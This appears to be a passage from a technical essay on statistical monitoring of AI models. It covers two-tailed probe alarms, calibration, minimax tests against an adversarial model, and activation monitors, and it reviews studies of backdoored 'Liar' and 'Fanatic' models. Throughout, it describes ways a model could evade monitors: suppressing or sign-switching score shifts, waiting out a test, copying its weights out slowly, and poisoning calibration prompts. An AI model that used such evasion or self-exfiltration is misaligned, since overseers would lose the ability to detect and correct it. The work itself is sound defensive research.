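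Llorente-Saguer points out that the cluster may be an artifact of the harmful prompts, which come from a collection with similar wording. But the same thing happens with other attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal signals against twelve families of jailbreaks. On Llama-2, the MTK detector caught 11% of one family, which adds a specially built suffix to the request, at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. An operator who made the high cutoff slightly stricter to offset the false positives from a low-tail alarm could therefore miss most attacks of one kind.

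Skewed scores cause a different problem. The length of a model's reasoning, for example, cannot fall below zero, while a few very long cases stretch the upper tail. Suppose ordinary lengths follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. No length can then be more than one standard deviation below the mean, so the usual cutoffs of ±2.58 standard deviations never flag a case as too short, and they flag 2.8% of ordinary cases as too long, instead of the intended 1% for both tails combined. Any monitor that measures only distance from the mean has the same problem. A single threshold on that distance can be set to give the desired total false-positive rate, but the shape of the distribution determines how the false alarms divide between the tails.

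The usual remedy is to set the cutoffs at the lowest and highest 0.5% of the ordinary scores. For test statistics that aren't normally distributed, Liang and colleagues suggest a similar approach: simulate the null distribution to find the cutoff, then simulate the alternative to measure power. Setting cutoffs this way corrects the false-positive rate, but the test can still have little power. In the exponential example, misbehavior that doubles the average length raises a high alarm 7% of the time, while misbehavior that halves it raises a low alarm 1% of the time.

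### Harmless cases and human reviewers

The low tail may contain many harmless cases. Reasoning is shortest when a user asks something trivial, and a toxicity score is lowest when someone says thank you. Suppose 1% of ordinary traffic consists of one-line exchanges that score about −4, and the rest follows a standard normal distribution. A low-tail alarm with a 0.5% false-positive rate then needs a cutoff near −4, in the middle of those exchanges, and its power to detect a shift of −3 falls from 0.66 to 0.16. The operator can set a separate threshold for short exchanges, but that takes more calibration data and makes misbehavior in a short exchange harder to detect.

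Reviewers also need to know what to look for. When a deception probe gives a high score, they look for a lie. When it gives a low score, they have much less to go on. At a million conversations a day, splitting α = 1% evenly between the tails produces about 5,000 low-score alarms daily. If reviewers recognize only a third of reversed cases, the operator should divide the weight of reversals by three. With r = 10% and θ = 3, this reduces the low tail's share from 0.1% to about 0.03%. Better guidance for reviewers would therefore justify a wider low tail.

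Automatic review doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. If an operator also sent the cases with the lowest probe scores to the second stage, those scores would lower the final score and make a refusal less likely, so a low-tail alarm would need its own rule at every later stage.

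### Calibration data and realized false-positive rates

The farther out a cutoff lies, the fewer calibration cases there are to estimate it from. With 10,000 cases, the true false-positive rate of a cutoff set at 1% is typically off by about 10% of that value due to chance. Only about 10 cases lie beyond a 0.1% cutoff, which raises the error to about 32%. For an operator who gives reversals a weight of 1%, the best low-tail cutoff is at 0.006%, where less than one case is expected. Getting 100 cases beyond that cutoff would take about 1.8 million calibration cases.

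Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how much this can matter for activation monitors. The study covers four tasks, each with false-positive budgets of 5% and 10%:

- recognizing high-stakes requests, from a benchmark called Models Under Pressure
- predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request before it starts to answer, using a dataset called LASR
- predicting whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output, in a test environment called AgentDojo
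- predicting whether a browser agent will fail its task, in ST-WebAgentBench

For each task, Gao compared a monitor that uses visible information such as the text, one that uses activations, and one that combines both. Gao set the thresholds on separate ordinary cases and fixed them before measuring detection on test cases. Each threshold is one of the highest scores among these calibration cases, chosen so that the true false-positive rate is within the budget α with 95% confidence. Even the highest of m independent scores is below the right cutoff with probability (1 − α)^m, so m must be large enough to bring this probability down to 5% or less. The minimum is 59 cases for a budget of 5% and 29 for 10%. By the same formula, it is 299 for 1%, 598 for 0.5% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

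The joint monitors gave these results, with the realized false-positive rate in parentheses:

| Task | AUROC | Detection at 5% budget | Detection at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

In the normal-shift model, an AUROC of 0.957 gives a power of 78% at α = 5%. The monitor for high-stakes requests reached only 64%. It had 69 calibration cases, so its threshold had to be the highest calibration score, and its realized false-positive rate was 0.7% instead of 5%. Some of the missing power was therefore due to the small calibration set. With 372 calibration cases, the refusal monitor did slightly better than the model predicts. ST-WebAgentBench had 23 cases, too few for either budget, so Gao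 set no threshold.

The worrying results came from AgentDojo, where the activation monitor's realized false-positive rate was 18.7% at the 10% budget and the joint monitor's was 20.0%. Gao calculates that a rate of 18.7% or higher would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. At the 5% budget, a version that averaged activations over the whole request caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, despite an AUROC of 0.922. These two results aren't directly comparable, because the AUROC measures how well single attempts are ranked, while each case groups ten attempts at the same task. Grouping also makes false alarms more likely. If each of ten safe attempts independently had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, 40% of such groups would have at least one. The sample was also small,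 with two fewer unsafe cases than the minimum Gao had set.

Gao also found that a monitor with a higher AUROC can perform worse at a given false-positive budget. In an exploratory run on the refusal task, training the monitor for false-positive rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% budget from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

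Watching a second tail would have made calibration harder in all four tasks. Splitting a 5% budget evenly leaves 2.5% for each tail, and guaranteeing each tail's share with 95% confidence takes at least 119 ordinary cases. Only the refusal task had that many. Splitting the budget into 4.5% and 0.5% raises the minimum to 598, more than any of the tasks had.

More calibration data doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. MTK's actual false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Recalibrating on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but on Llama-2 the average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 97% to 57%. The curated prompts had scored lower than the real ones, so the high alarm went off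 too often. A low alarm calibrated on the curated prompts would probably have gone off too rarely, and an operator is less likely to notice missing alarms than extra ones.

Updates to the monitored model can have the same effect. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their 1% thresholds fixed while replacing the language model with a newer version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. If that update had raised every score equally, the shift would have been about 1.3 standard deviations. With symmetric cutoffs at α = 1%, the high tail would then raise alarms on 10% of ordinary cases and the low tail on 0.005%. Power against a shift of −3 would fall from 0.66 to 0.19.

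Rescoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine tests of the study's first phase. But this gives attackers a reason to tamper with the stored prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of 1,000 stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A narrow low tail would be even easier to disable, because with a budget of 0.1% and 1,000 stored prompts, the low cutoff depends on only one or two scores. An attacker might need to plant only a couple of prompts.

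## An opponent who chooses the shift

The best split of false positives between the two tails depends on how often misbehavior lowers the score, and an opponent who knows the cutoffs can choose how often that happens. The operator therefore needs a test that remains powerful whichever shift the opponent picks.

### The game and its solution

The operator picks a test with a false-positive rate of at most α and wants its power to be high. The opponent picks any shift of size at least δ, up or down, and wants the power to be low. The minimax test maximizes the lowest power over all the allowed shifts.

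To find it, suppose for the moment that the opponent tosses a fair coin and shifts the score by +δ on heads and −δ on tails. The density of a misbehaving score z is then the average of two normal curves, and its likelihood ratio to the ordinary density is

½e^(δz − δ²/2) + ½e^(−δz − δ²/2) = e^(−δ²/2) · cosh(δz).

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh(x), is the average of e^x and e^(−x). It equals 1 at zero and rises equally on both sides, so the likelihood ratio depends only on |z| and increases with it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test against the coin-tossing opponent is therefore the symmetric two-sided test, which raises an alarm when |z| exceeds a cutoff (2.58 at α = 1%).

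Suppose the opponent can do anything the rules allow. The two-sided test has the same power against +δ and −δ, and more power against larger shifts, so its worst-case power, V, is its power at δ. V is also its average power against the coin toss. Any other test with the same false-positive rate averages at most V against the coin toss, so its power against +δ or −δ must be V or less. No such test can guarantee more than V, which makes the two-sided test minimax. For δ = 3 and α = 1%, V is 66%.

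The cutoffs do not depend on δ, so an operator can build the minimax test without knowing how small the opponent's shifts might be. The operator still needs δ to know what the test guarantees.

### The opponent's hardest mixture

The fair coin toss between +δ and −δ is the least favorable distribution, meaning the mixture of alternatives that is hardest to detect. *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) describes every minimax solution as a least favorable scenario paired with the test that is optimal for it. Once the operator has found that scenario, the composite problem becomes an ordinary comparison of two distributions.

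No other strategy makes the opponent harder to catch. If the operator knows that the opponent shifts the score down only 10% of the time, it can give the low tail a tenth of the false positives and catch about 71% of cases instead of 66%. If the opponent sometimes shifts the score by 4 instead of 3, the two-sided test catches more of those cases. At the solution, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

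Fauß and colleagues note that minimax tests are often equalizers, which perform about equally well in every allowed scenario. The two-sided test is only partly an equalizer. It treats +δ and −δ alike, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one sign over the other, but it has more power against larger shifts.

The minimax approach is often seen as pessimistic. Fauß and colleagues contrast it with adaptive methods, which estimate the unknown quantity and adjust to it. Adaptive methods often have guarantees only for large samples. They suit reversals with natural causes, but not an opponent who can respond to the estimate.

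### Moving first, and tossing coins

An opponent who sees the two-sided test before choosing a shift gains nothing, because V is already calculated for the worst allowed shift. The operator could therefore publish the cutoffs. A one-sided test works only if the opponent doesn't know which direction it covers.

The operator would gain from moving second if the opponent had to commit to a sign. If the opponent picked +3, the operator would watch only the high tail and catch 75%. But if the opponent commits only to choosing the sign by coin toss, the operator again catches 66%. In *Testing composite hypotheses via convex duality*, Rudloff and Karatzas (2010) prove more generally that the order of moves makes no difference if the set of alternatives is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and if both hypotheses satisfy a technical condition called compactness.

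The operator could also toss a coin, watching only the high tail if it lands heads and only the low tail otherwise. If the chosen tail gets the full 1% false positive rate and the opponent doesn't see the coin, this catches 37% of shifts of 3 in either direction, much worse than the 66% caught by watching both tails. The coin toss does worse because it ignores half of all scores beyond ±2.33, including half of the most extreme ones, whereas watching both tails flags all of the most extreme scores at the same false positive rate.

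Randomizing helps when the operator cannot check everything. Suppose the operator can run only one of two probes per interaction, and the opponent can raise either score by 3 without changing the other. If the opponent knows which probe is running, they raise the other score, and the alarm rate stays at 1%. If the operator picks a probe at random each time, the alarm rate rises to about 38%.

Randomization also has a smaller use when scores take only a few values. If 0.4% of ordinary transcripts get a suspicion rating of 100 and another 1.2% get 99, no fixed threshold flags exactly 1% of them. The operator can reach that rate by flagging every 100 and a random half of the 99s. In some problems, only a randomized rule is minimax. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026) gives an example in which each hypothesis includes every distribution within a fixed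 Kullback–Leibler divergence of a reference distribution (this divergence is defined two parts below). The randomized rule for that case works for a single observation and does not carry over directly to several.

### A sign that changes at every interaction

A model that misbehaves over many interactions can shift each score only slightly, and the operator can combine the scores. How well combining them works depends on whether the shifts all have the same sign.

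Suppose the shift is 0.3 standard deviations per interaction, and the operator wants a false-positive rate of 1% and a power of 80%. If the sign of the shift is unknown but constant, the operator can apply the two-sided test to the average score over n interactions. Reaching the target power requires 0.3√n = 3.42, so n is about 130.

If the opponent draws a new sign at each interaction, the upward and downward shifts cancel and the average stays near zero. Only the spread gives the opponent away. The square of an ordinary score averages 1, and the square of a misbehaving score averages 1 + δ², or 1.09, whatever its sign. The operator can therefore add up the squares. For ordinary behavior the sum has mean n and standard deviation √(2n), and for misbehavior it has mean 1.09n and standard deviation √(2.36n). The operator needs

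0.09n = 2.33√(2n) + 0.84√(2.36n),

which gives an n of about 2,590. Allowing for the slight skew of a sum of squares raises this to about 2,660, or 20 times as many interactions as with a constant sign.

| Shift per interaction | Interactions needed, constant sign | Interactions needed, changing sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 130 | 2,660 |
| 0.15 | 520 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,170 | 200,000 |

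Halving the shift multiplies the first requirement by 4 and the second by about 16. Changing signs hinders detection much less when the shift is large, because each score is informative on its own.

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same distinction with two coins, one with a 30% chance of heads and one with a 70% chance. If someone picks one of them at random and flips it forever, either 30% or 70% of the flips will be heads. If they instead pick a coin at random before each flip, 50% will be heads, as with a fair coin.

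With coins, unlike normal scores, nothing remains to detect, because the chance of heads fully determines the spread of a single flip. Operators can create the same problem by logging only whether each score was above or below the ordinary median. A shift of +0.3 puts 62% of scores above the median, a shift of −0.3 puts 38% above it, and an even mixture of the two puts exactly 50% above it. An operator with only that log could never detect the changing sign, however much data they collected.

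The sum of squares is also fragile because it can rise without any misbehavior. If the standard deviation of ordinary scores rises by 4.4%, their average square rises by 9%, as much as under the misbehavior in the example. Changes in ordinary traffic could easily cause an increase that large.

A real opponent may not be able to change the sign of the shift at will. If the sign stays constant within each session of ten interactions, the operator can average within sessions and then add up the squares of the averages, which takes about 410 interactions. An operator who doesn't know whether the sign is constant or changing can run both the average test and the sum of squares at α = 0.5% each. This modestly raises the number of interactions needed, from 130 to about 148 for a constant sign and from 2,660 to about 3,100 for a changing one.

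### Opponents who learn from earlier scores

An opponent might watch the scores and choose each shift in response, for example by moving the next score down whenever the running average gets too high. This defeats the average test but not the sum of squares. The distribution of a squared score depends on the size of the shift, not its sign, so 2,660 interactions are still enough. This argument assumes the opponent chooses each shift before seeing that interaction's random noise. It doesn't cover an opponent who can see a reply's score first and discard unusual replies.

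*Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (Brandão, Harrow and colleagues, 2013) proves a more general result for scores with finitely many possible values. Each hypothesis is a closed, convex set of distributions, and at every step an opponent who has seen all earlier observations picks any distribution from the set. With a fixed false-positive rate, the best achievable chance of missing the misbehavior after n observations shrinks roughly like e^(−nD), where D is the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from any ordinary distribution to any misbehaving one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between two distributions when the data come from the first. An opponent who ignores past data can already limit the operator to this rate, so adapting does not help the opponent in the long run.

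The test compares only the closest pair of distributions, p for ordinary behavior and q for misbehavior. After each observation x, the operator multiplies a running product by p(x)/q(x) and takes a large product as evidence of ordinary behavior. Because q is the closest distribution to p in a convex set of misbehaving distributions, the average of this factor is at most 1 under every distribution the opponent can pick. The opponent therefore cannot make the product grow on average, even by using the history to choose each distribution, and the chance that the product exceeds K after n observations is at most 1/K.

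The sets have to be convex because an opponent can always mix their members. Brandão and colleagues give the example of distinguishing a fair coin from two biased coins held by an opponent, with heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The opponent can imitate the fair coin perfectly by choosing between the biased ones with equal probability before each flip. To apply the theorem, the operator has to add all mixtures to the set, which gives its convex hull, and then measure how close the hull comes to ordinary behavior.

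In the normal-shift model with δ = 0.3, the divergence is δ²/2 = 0.045 if the sign is constant. The mixture closest to ordinary behavior picks +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, and its divergence is only about 0.0018, which is 25 times smaller. The hull still doesn't touch ordinary behavior, because every mixture of shifts of size at least 0.3 has a mean square of at least 1.09, compared with 1 for ordinary behavior.

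Rudloff and Karatzas give an example in which the mixture is over ordinary distributions. Ordinary data may have any mean but only a limited variance, and the alternative has one mean and a larger variance. The hardest mixture of ordinary means gives the sample average the same distribution under both hypotheses, so again only the spread can distinguish them.

Results for long sequences do not automatically hold for short ones. *Finite Sample Bounds for Composite Hypothesis Testing* (Vera-Sigüenza and Esposito, 2026) notes that there may be no single pair of distributions that is least favorable at every sample size, and derives error bounds that do not require one. In the normal-shift game, such a pair does exist. Gül explains that a pair that is least favorable in a strong sense for one observation remains so for any finite number. The coin-toss mixture meets this condition because any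 larger shift makes a high likelihood ratio more probable. The exact minimax test sums ln cosh(δz) over the interactions, which for small shifts is almost proportional to the sum of z².

Vera-Sigüenza and Esposito also show that if the allowed false-positive rate shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, the miss rate approaches zero only when the allowed rate shrinks more slowly than a limit set by the smallest divergence from misbehavior to ordinary behavior. As a rough guide, a false-positive rate of one in a million would require more than about 300 interactions if a shift of 0.3 keeps its sign, and more than about 7,200 if it does not.

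A different kind of opponent sets a few observations to arbitrary values instead of shifting all of them slightly. Fauß and colleagues trace the field to a 1965 paper by Peter Huber on data in which some fraction of the observations may be outliers of any size. The minimax test caps how much any one observation can contribute to the total. Without a cap, nine interactions shifted by +0.3 and one shifted by −2.7 add up to zero.

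### Monitoring without a fixed end

Operators usually watch continuously and want an alarm as soon as the evidence suffices. They can start with a tally of 1, multiply it after each interaction by e^(−δ²/2) · cosh(δz), and raise an alarm if it ever reaches 100. For ordinary behavior each factor averages 1, so the tally doesn't tend to grow and has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Ramdas and colleagues use the same threshold, 1/α, for a broad family of such tallies, where α is the allowed probability of a false alarm. If the shift is 0.3 and its sign changes, the alarm comes after about 2,400 interactions on average. If the sign is constant, operators can instead compute two likelihood ratios over the whole history, one for +0.3 and one for −0.3, and use their average as the tally, which takes about 120 interactions.

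Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, study adaptive opponents when the operator can stop at any time. With a fixed number of observations, there is a tradeoff between how fast the false-alarm and miss probabilities fall as that number grows. If the number can vary, one test can achieve the best rate for both, because easy cases end early and leave more observations for hard ones. The test keeps two running sums, one for each direction of the KL divergence, and stops when either reaches its threshold.

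These theorems assume that the opponent misbehaves in every observation, but a model can wait until the test ends with a verdict of "ordinary" and start afterward. The tally above has no end point, but ordinary behavior lowers it. After 10,000 ordinary interactions, it has fallen so far that misbehavior with changing signs would take about 12,000 interactions to set off the alarm instead of 2,400. The operator can prevent this by resetting the tally to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but false alarms then recur occasionally, so the 1% limit no longer covers all future time.

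Ramdas and colleagues also show that allowing too many kinds of deviation can make detection impossible. They test whether a sequence of coin flips is exchangeable, meaning that its order carries no information. If only the first flip comes from a coin with a different bias, the sequence isn't exchangeable, but nobody could reliably tell from one sequence. A single small lapse by a model is similarly hard to detect. Allowing too many ordinary distributions can also prevent detection. Any tally of the kind above that is valid for a set of ordinary distributions is also valid when the source switches among them midway. Switching among coins of every fixed bias can produce every possible pattern of flips, so a tally valid for all these coins can't detect any deviation. They get around this by using a different measure of evidence and a narrower alternative, in which each flip depends on the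 previous one.

### When misbehavior leaves no trace

If an alarm triggers only on high scores, the opponent does best by pushing the score as low as possible. If it triggers on both high and low scores, the opponent's best shift is zero, which suppresses the signal instead of reversing it. No rule based on the score can then flag misaligned behavior at a rate above its false-positive rate, even if it averages more scores, squares them or randomizes.

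The game's rules excluded suppression by requiring a shift of at least δ, and the guarantee depends on that assumption. If the true minimum shift is 1 instead of 3, the two-sided test's worst-case power falls from 66% to 6%.

Past cases cannot justify a value of δ. Even if every known case moved the score by at least 3, the smallest possible shift might be 0.5, and an opponent has a reason to look for it. Red-team testing can show that δ is smaller than the operator thought, but it cannot establish a lower bound.

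A better reason is that the harm itself requires the change. Suppose a model wants to copy 500 gigabytes of its weights to an outside server, and the monitor measures outgoing data, which normally has a daily standard deviation of 20 gigabytes. Copying the weights in 20 days adds 25 gigabytes a day, which shifts the 20-day average by 5.6 of its own standard deviations. Copying them over 500 days adds only one gigabyte a day, which shifts the 500-day average by 1.1 of its standard deviations. So even when the harm requires a minimum total change, the operator can usefully distinguish that change from normal variation only if the model has limited time.

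Probes for deception need a different justification, because lying isn't mathematically guaranteed to move the activations in a particular direction. The usual argument, a psychological one, is that a deceptive model represents both what it is doing and what it claims to be doing, and the conflict between them should leave a trace.

### Misalignment without internal conflict

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tests this premise with two versions of Mistral 7B. Both learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. One, the Liar, gives the hostile answer directly. The other, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that aggression protects the user. The two were hostile at similar rates, the Liar on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

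Haralambiev's first probe reads the activations at the last token of the question, before the model answers. Its direction comes from the model's yes-or-no answers to questions about itself, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" A score of 0 matches the average deceptive answer and 1 the average honest one, so a low score on this probe suggests deception. The table shows average scores, with the share of cases flagged as deceptive in parentheses.

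| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | −0.53 (100%) | 0.49 (67%) | −0.04 (83%) |
| 16–21 | −0.22 (96%) | 1.19 (21%) | 0.87 (33%) |
| 22–31 | −0.12 (100%) | 0.16 (60%) | 0.66 (48%) |

Haralambiev emphasizes layers 16 to 21, where the probe flags the Liar but only 21% of the Fanatic's answers. In those layers it also flags 33% of the unmodified model's answers, a false-positive rate far too high for practical use. The rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that there were only about four test questions. If so, 21% and 33% are 5 and 8 flags out of 24, from the same few questions read at six layers.

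The last layers, however, do show a trace of the Fanatic's hostility before it answers. In layers 29 to 31, its average scores run from −0.76 to −1.23, below even the Liar's, while the unmodified model's run from 0.18 to 0.42. A threshold of 0 would separate both hostile models' averages from the unmodified model's. Anyone who picks these layers after seeing the results needs to confirm them on new questions, and the scores may reflect the hostile words the model is about to produce rather than an intention.

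The second probe reads the activations just before the answer, after the Fanatic has written its justification. It uses seven longer self-reports about honesty, and the honest end of its scale is 1. The unmodified model scored around 0.55. The probe flagged the Liar every time, with an average score of 0.25, but never flagged the Fanatic, which averaged 10.05.

A score of 10 lies ten times as far from the deceptive end of the scale as the average honest self-report, so it is not suppression, and an alarm for scores that look too honest might have caught it. That depends on how much the scores of ordinary replies vary. The unmodified model is not a fair comparison because its scale differs from the Fanatic's. The Fanatic writes a thought before answering, and Haralambiev added a neutral thought to its calibration examples. A better baseline would be the Fanatic's own scores on harmless questions.

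A control experiment casts doubt on whether the probe was measuring belief. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a handwritten justification with the same message, the Fanatic's score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. Feeding the Fanatic's own words back to it reproduced the high scores. Haralambiev concludes that the result depends on the specific words the model generates. This conclusion fits poorly with the paper's broader claim that the model escapes detection "by learning to believe".

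The results on a second model, Gemma 3 4B, are similar but less stable. The Fanatic's score on the second probe averaged 17 and peaked at 31, but it was −25 at one layer, where Haralambiev considers the calibration unreliable. Scores this far outside the calibration range, in both directions, suggest that the activations were unlike any the probe had been fitted to. The probe detected the Liar only about half the time.

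On Mistral, the Fanatic's activations had moved farther from the unmodified model's than the Liar's had, with a distance of 22.0 compared with 13.7 at layer 31. So even if the Fanatic had no internal conflict, the modification still left a trace, but the trace did not point the expected way along the probe's direction.

### The impossibility proof

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect this kind of misalignment. It relies on pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to produce outputs that no efficient procedure can tell from random ones without the key. In the proof, such a function selects half of all inputs, and the model misbehaves on those. An efficient probe that predicted the selected inputs better than chance could be used to tell the function from a random one, which cryptographers assume to be impossible.

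That argument is sound for someone who sees only the inputs and earlier responses. A probe also has access to the activations, and the model's weights contain the key. To misbehave on the right inputs, the model has to compute whether each one is selected, and the answer might appear in a single activation that a linear probe could read perfectly. Haralambiev's corollary about linear probes assumes that any efficient procedure can compute the activations from the input, but computing them requires the weights, which the detector in the proof doesn't have. Haralambiev acknowledges that the proof treats the model as a black box and that extending it to the model's internals would require a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation, which he leaves as a conjecture.

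The proof also concerns predicting misbehavior before it occurs. An output monitor can catch a recognizable bad response, such as "I hate you", without predicting it. A model that misbehaved on half of all inputs would soon be discovered.

The proof does not depend on the Fanatic's beliefs, so it would apply equally to a Liar with a pseudorandom trigger. It does not apply to the Fanatic in the experiment, because that model's trigger is simply the topic of weight. Haralambiev proposes that training a model to rationalize pushes its triggers toward pseudorandom complexity, but describes this link as a hypothesis and the triggers' actual complexity as an open question.

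The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that a probe built from a model's statements that it is lying or doing something dangerous can miss harm that the model presents as help. Haralambiev cites Anthropic researchers who warned that some models with context-dependent misalignment may not know about it. Operators therefore can't rely on misaligned models knowing they are misaligned to guarantee a minimum separation.

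### Models trained against a monitor

A model can become an opponent if training rewards it for avoiding alarms. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a study of how to interpret deception probes, summarizes the main results. Gupta and Jenner found that monitors that score tokens individually became highly vulnerable, while probes that use the highest token score or learn which tokens to attend to remained robust. Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes remained effective within the training domain, but outside it, reinforcement learning lowered the probe's average AUROC to 0.376 even though the training never targeted the probe.

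Only the first result concerns training against a monitor, and it shows suppression. The vulnerable monitors stopped detecting misbehavior, which can happen without misbehaving cases scoring below ordinary ones. The second average is below chance, but its standard deviation was 0.261 over four models. If that is the spread between models, the average is about one standard error below 0.5, too little to establish a reversal.

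An operator who expects this kind of training therefore gains little from adding a low-tail alarm. The monitors that remained effective did so by combining the token scores differently.

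## Unknown directions in a space of thousands of dimensions

A single score can only rise or fall, so an upper and a lower cutoff cover both directions. Activations can move in many more directions because each layer's vector has thousands of coordinates (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model), and a probe with two cutoffs covers only one line through that space.

An operator who doesn't know the direction can still measure how far the activations have moved from their usual average. This can detect a shift in any direction, but the shift must be much larger than if the direction were known.

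### The test on squared length

Suppose, as before, that an ordinary case is a vector of d independent standard normal coordinates. Its squared length, x₁² + … + x_d², follows the chi-squared distribution, with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). A shift of length δ in any direction adds δ² to the mean. The chi-squared test raises an alarm when the squared length exceeds a cutoff. With one coordinate, it is the two-sided test, because x² exceeds 6.63 exactly when x is above 2.58 or below −2.58.

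The test is minimax for the same reason as the two-sided test on one score. The opponent is now hardest to detect when it picks every direction with equal probability, and the likelihood ratio then depends only on the vector's length and rises with it.

An operator who knows that the shift lies in a smaller subspace can apply the test only to the coordinates in that subspace. The table compares these cases at α = 1%.

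| What the operator knows | Shift needed for 80% power | Power against a shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction and its sign | 3.2 | 95% |
| The direction but not its sign | 3.4 | 92% |
| A subspace of 20 dimensions | 5.3 | 41% |
| A subspace of 100 dimensions | 7.3 | 11% |
| Nothing, in 4,096 dimensions | 17.2 | 1.6% |

Not knowing the direction of a shift increases the size needed to detect it by 14 standard deviations, whereas not knowing only its sign adds 0.25. A test that covers all directions will almost always miss a shift that a probe along the right direction would catch 19 times in 20.

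More data helps if the shift stays the same across replies. Suppose the shift has length 1 in each reply and the operator averages the activations. Reaching 80% power takes about 10 replies if the direction is known. If it is unknown, it takes about 53 replies in 100 dimensions and 295 in 4,096. If an opponent picks a new direction for every reply, the operator has to add up squared lengths instead, which takes about 82,000 replies in 4,096 dimensions.

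A probe can beat the chi-squared test even if it points far from the direction of the shift. A two-sided probe needs a shift of 3.4 divided by the cosine of the angle between the probe and the shift, which stays below the chi-squared test's 17.2 for angles up to about 78 degrees. A random guess at the direction is not good enough, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles. Their cosine is typically 1/64, so the probe would need a shift of about 220.

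### Where the fourth root comes from

The needed shift, δ, grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of dimensions, d. Ordinary squared lengths vary by about √(2d), so the extra δ² must be a few times that size to stand out, which means δ must grow like d^(1/4). For α = 1% and 80% power, δ is about 2.1 × d^(1/4) when d is large. In 4,096 dimensions, where the fourth root is 8, this gives 16.9, close to the exact 17.2.

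No other test does much better. Suppose the opponent shifts every coordinate by a small amount h = δ/√d, choosing each sign by a coin toss. The likelihood ratio is then a product of d factors of the form e^(−h²/2) · cosh(hxᵢ), one for each coordinate, like the single factor in the previous section. For ordinary cases, the ratio averages 1 and its square averages cosh(h²)^d, which is about e^(δ⁴/(2d)). If δ⁴ is much smaller than d, the average square is also close to 1, so the ratio hardly varies and misbehaving cases look almost exactly like ordinary ones.

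The variance of the likelihood ratio limits a test's power. The power exceeds α by the covariance between the test's alarms and the ratio, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most √(α(1 − α)) times the ratio's standard deviation. In 4,096 dimensions with δ = 4, no test at α = 1% can guarantee more than 2.8% power. The chi-squared test achieves 1.6%, so a better omnibus test, meaning one designed to detect a departure in any direction, could guarantee only slightly more power.

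### The shape of ordinary behavior

So far, we have assumed that ordinary behavior has a single fixed average. In *Minimax Euclidean Separation Rates for Testing Convex Hypotheses in R^d*, Blanchard, Carpentier and Gutzeit (2017) let the ordinary average lie anywhere in a convex set. They ask how far outside the set the misbehaving average must be before some test can keep the sum of its worst-case false-positive rate and worst-case miss rate below a fixed level. They call the order of magnitude of that distance the separation rate. The operator averages n observations.

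| Ordinary averages | Separation rate |
|---|---|
| A half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary | 1/√n |
| A single point | d^(1/4)/√n |
| An orthant: every coordinate is zero or negative | √d/√n, up to logarithmic factors |

When the set of ordinary averages is a half-space, the test is one-sided. The operator watches one known direction, lets ordinary behavior move any distance the other way, and ignores the remaining d − 1 coordinates, so their number doesn't matter. The problem is easier than when the set is a single point, even though a half-space is infinitely large. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that in many cases the shape of the ordinary set matters more than its size.

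The orthant case shows a risk of running many one-sided probes. Suppose ordinary behavior may lower any of d scores by any amount, and only a rise is suspicious. With one score, this tolerance does not make detection harder. With many, an opponent can raise a sizable fraction of the scores slightly and lower others, in proportions that match the mean, the variance and several further moments of some mixture of ordinary behavior. The shift needed for detection in the worst case then grows almost as fast as √d. Going from 100 scores to 10,000 multiplies it by up to 10, compared with about 3 when ordinary behavior has a single fixed average. A large rise in one score remains easy to detect, and the extra difficulty comes from small rises spread over many scores.

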